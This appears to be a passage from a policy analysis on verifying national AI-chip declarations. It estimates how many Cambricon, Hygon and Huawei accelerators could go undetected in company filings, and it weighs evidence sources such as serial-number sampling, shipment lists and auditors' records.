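| Maker and period | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | Lowest plausible count | Largest unnoticed omission | Share missing |
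|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon, 2025 | 28,500 | 25,900 | 2,600 | 9% |
| Hygon, 2023–2025 | 26,600 | 8,300 | 18,300 | 69% |
| Huawei, 2025, using analysts' estimates | 530,000 | 450,000 | 80,000 | 15% |
| Huawei, 2025, using only its own statements | 530,000 | 88,500 | 441,500 | 83% |

Cambricon's filings are useful for checking a declaration because the company has one main product and publishes a table of unit figures. The low end of the range estimated from them is 100,000 chips, so the government could hide about 10,000 of the 110,000 or so that Cambricon sold in 2025 without contradicting the filings. The accounts would also help an inspector notice if officials had copied the sales figures and left out the 15,000 or so unsold chips.

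Hygon's accounts are consistent with as few as 50,000 DCUs. If the true number is 160,000, a declaration could omit 110,000 of them without contradicting the accounts.

The check on Huawei's row depends on which source the inspector trusts. Epoch AI estimates 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, and the 170,000 difference between those figures is six times Cambricon's entire sales that year. Because the estimate comes from outside analysts, a Chinese official could dismiss it as guesswork. Huawei's own accounts provide no lower limit. The closest thing to one is Eric Xu's SuperPoD figure, which implies about 115,000 Ascend 910Cs.

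If China declared only one national total, the filings would be almost useless for checking it. Officials could leave out every chip that Cambricon sold in 2025, and the missing 28,500 H100-equivalents would fall within the uncertainty about Huawei's chips. A breakdown by maker and model would prevent this, but a government that wanted to hide chips would then choose Huawei's, so good filings from one company mostly affect whose chips would be hidden.

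The number of chips that could go unnoticed if omitted at the best-documented maker is large enough to train a serious model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model, on chips about as fast as H100s. Chips with the combined rated speed of 2,600 H100s could do that in about 45 days, and the equivalent of 80,000 H100s could do it in a day and a half. Real clusters would take longer, since Chinese chips tend to fall short of their ratings and very large clusters lose time to communication.

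A shortfall doesn't prove cheating either, because exported chips belong in another country's declaration. Epoch AI assigns every Ascend to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad. If Huawei had exported 20,000 Ascend 910Cs, a correct Chinese declaration would look about 15,000 H100-equivalents short.

### When companies know the records will be used

Reports published before an agreement are hard to change afterwards. Exchanges, brokers and data companies around the world have copies of Cambricon's 2025 annual report, and its numbers depend on one another. Removing 20,000 chips from the unit table would also mean changing the revenue, costs, inventory and the growth rates in the following year's report. A company can restate old figures, as Huawei did with its 2024 revenue by business, but the first version remains available for comparison.

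Old reports go out of date quickly. The official total grew by 146 percent in the year to September 2026, so records that stopped in September 2025 would cover at most 41 percent of the total a year later. If growth continued at that rate, they would cover at most 17 percent after two years.

Future reports could become less informative without anyone lying. Companies already withhold details under the disclosure exemption, even when the exchange asks for them directly. When Intellifusion answered the Shanghai exchange's questions about its annual report in July 2026, it said it had left parts out of the published version as commercial secrets. If Cambricon dropped its unit table, an analyst would have to estimate the number of chips by dividing revenue by a market price, which gives 91,000 to 122,000 for 2025. The largest omission that could go unnoticed would then roughly double, to about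 19,000 chips, or 5,000 H100-equivalents. If Cambricon also stopped reporting cloud revenue separately and sold more of other products, its accounts could become as hard to use as Hygon's.

Delisting a company would end its public reports, but it would be expensive and obvious. Someone would have to buy out the public shareholders, and Cambricon was still worth roughly 600 billion yuan in October 2026. An inspector would reasonably treat a sudden delisting as a reason to examine that company more closely.

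Moving sales to an unlisted firm would be harder to detect. A listed maker could license its design to a private company, which would order the wafers and sell the chips. The listed maker's unit table would then be accurate but exclude those chips. A normal royalty would stand out in the listed maker's accounts. Cambricon earned only 412,000 yuan from licences in 2024, while a 5 percent royalty on 100,000 chips at the 2025 price would be about 294 million yuan. But the private company could pay nothing or disguise the payment.

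The simplest method, which needs no new arrangement, would be for the government to place sensitive orders with Huawei. Huawei publishes no chip numbers, and DIGITIMES expects it to have more than half of the domestic market for high-end accelerators in 2026.

China has previously stopped volunteering information about its computers. Its institutions used to submit their machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. They stopped giving details of the most advanced ones as tensions with the United States rose, according to Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, in The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). An agreement could help prevent this from happening again by requiring chip makers to keep publishing at least as much as they did before it was signed.

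### Which extra records would help most

Shipment lists with serial numbers would help most, because they let an inspector ask to see particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are on site only if they have a record of which ones should be there. The inspector should choose a sample of chips to check from the maker's shipment list, because a sample drawn from the declaration can confirm that declared chips exist but can't reveal chips that the declaration leaves out.

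If a share *p* of the shipped chips is missing from the declaration, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of *n* is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Share missing | Serial numbers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Checking 59 chips could therefore reveal an omission too small to show up even in Cambricon's accounts. One missing chip might be an honest mistake, so inspectors would need to follow it up. They would also have to watch for swapped serial-number labels. The method fails if the maker leaves the hidden chips off its list.

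Serial numbers can help with that problem too, if a maker numbers its chips in sequence. Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production in the Second World War. If inspectors read *k* randomly chosen numbers and the highest is *m*, the estimated total is *m + m/k − 1*. If they read 50 numbers and the highest is 98,000, the estimate is about 99,960. A shipment list with only 70,000 entries would then need explaining. A maker that expected this check could switch to random numbers, so the method works best on chips that have already been sold.

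The United States already requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Chinese government's monitoring platform covered 1,129 computing facilities by the end of 2025, according to CCPIT. If the platform records the number and model of chips at each facility, it holds much of the data a declaration would need. That data would be most useful to inspectors if China handed over a copy from before the negotiations began.

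The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish unit tables by product. A separate row for DCUs would replace Hygon's wide range with a single number. A similar table from Huawei would be far more useful, and it should list each model separately and include the chips Huawei keeps for its own data centres.

Auditors' working papers could show whether these tables are accurate. They typically include notes from stock counts, letters in which customers confirm what they bought or owe, and copies of large contracts. They would name many of the buyers that annual reports leave out, and those for past years already exist. China restricts what auditors can give to foreign authorities, so an agreement would have to provide explicitly for access.

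But auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and that standard is too loose for counting chips at a company as big as Huawei. At Cambricon's cost per chip, 50,000 accelerators would cost about 1.3 billion yuan, or 0.15 percent of Huawei's 2025 revenue. Huawei's auditor might reasonably ignore a discrepancy of that size.
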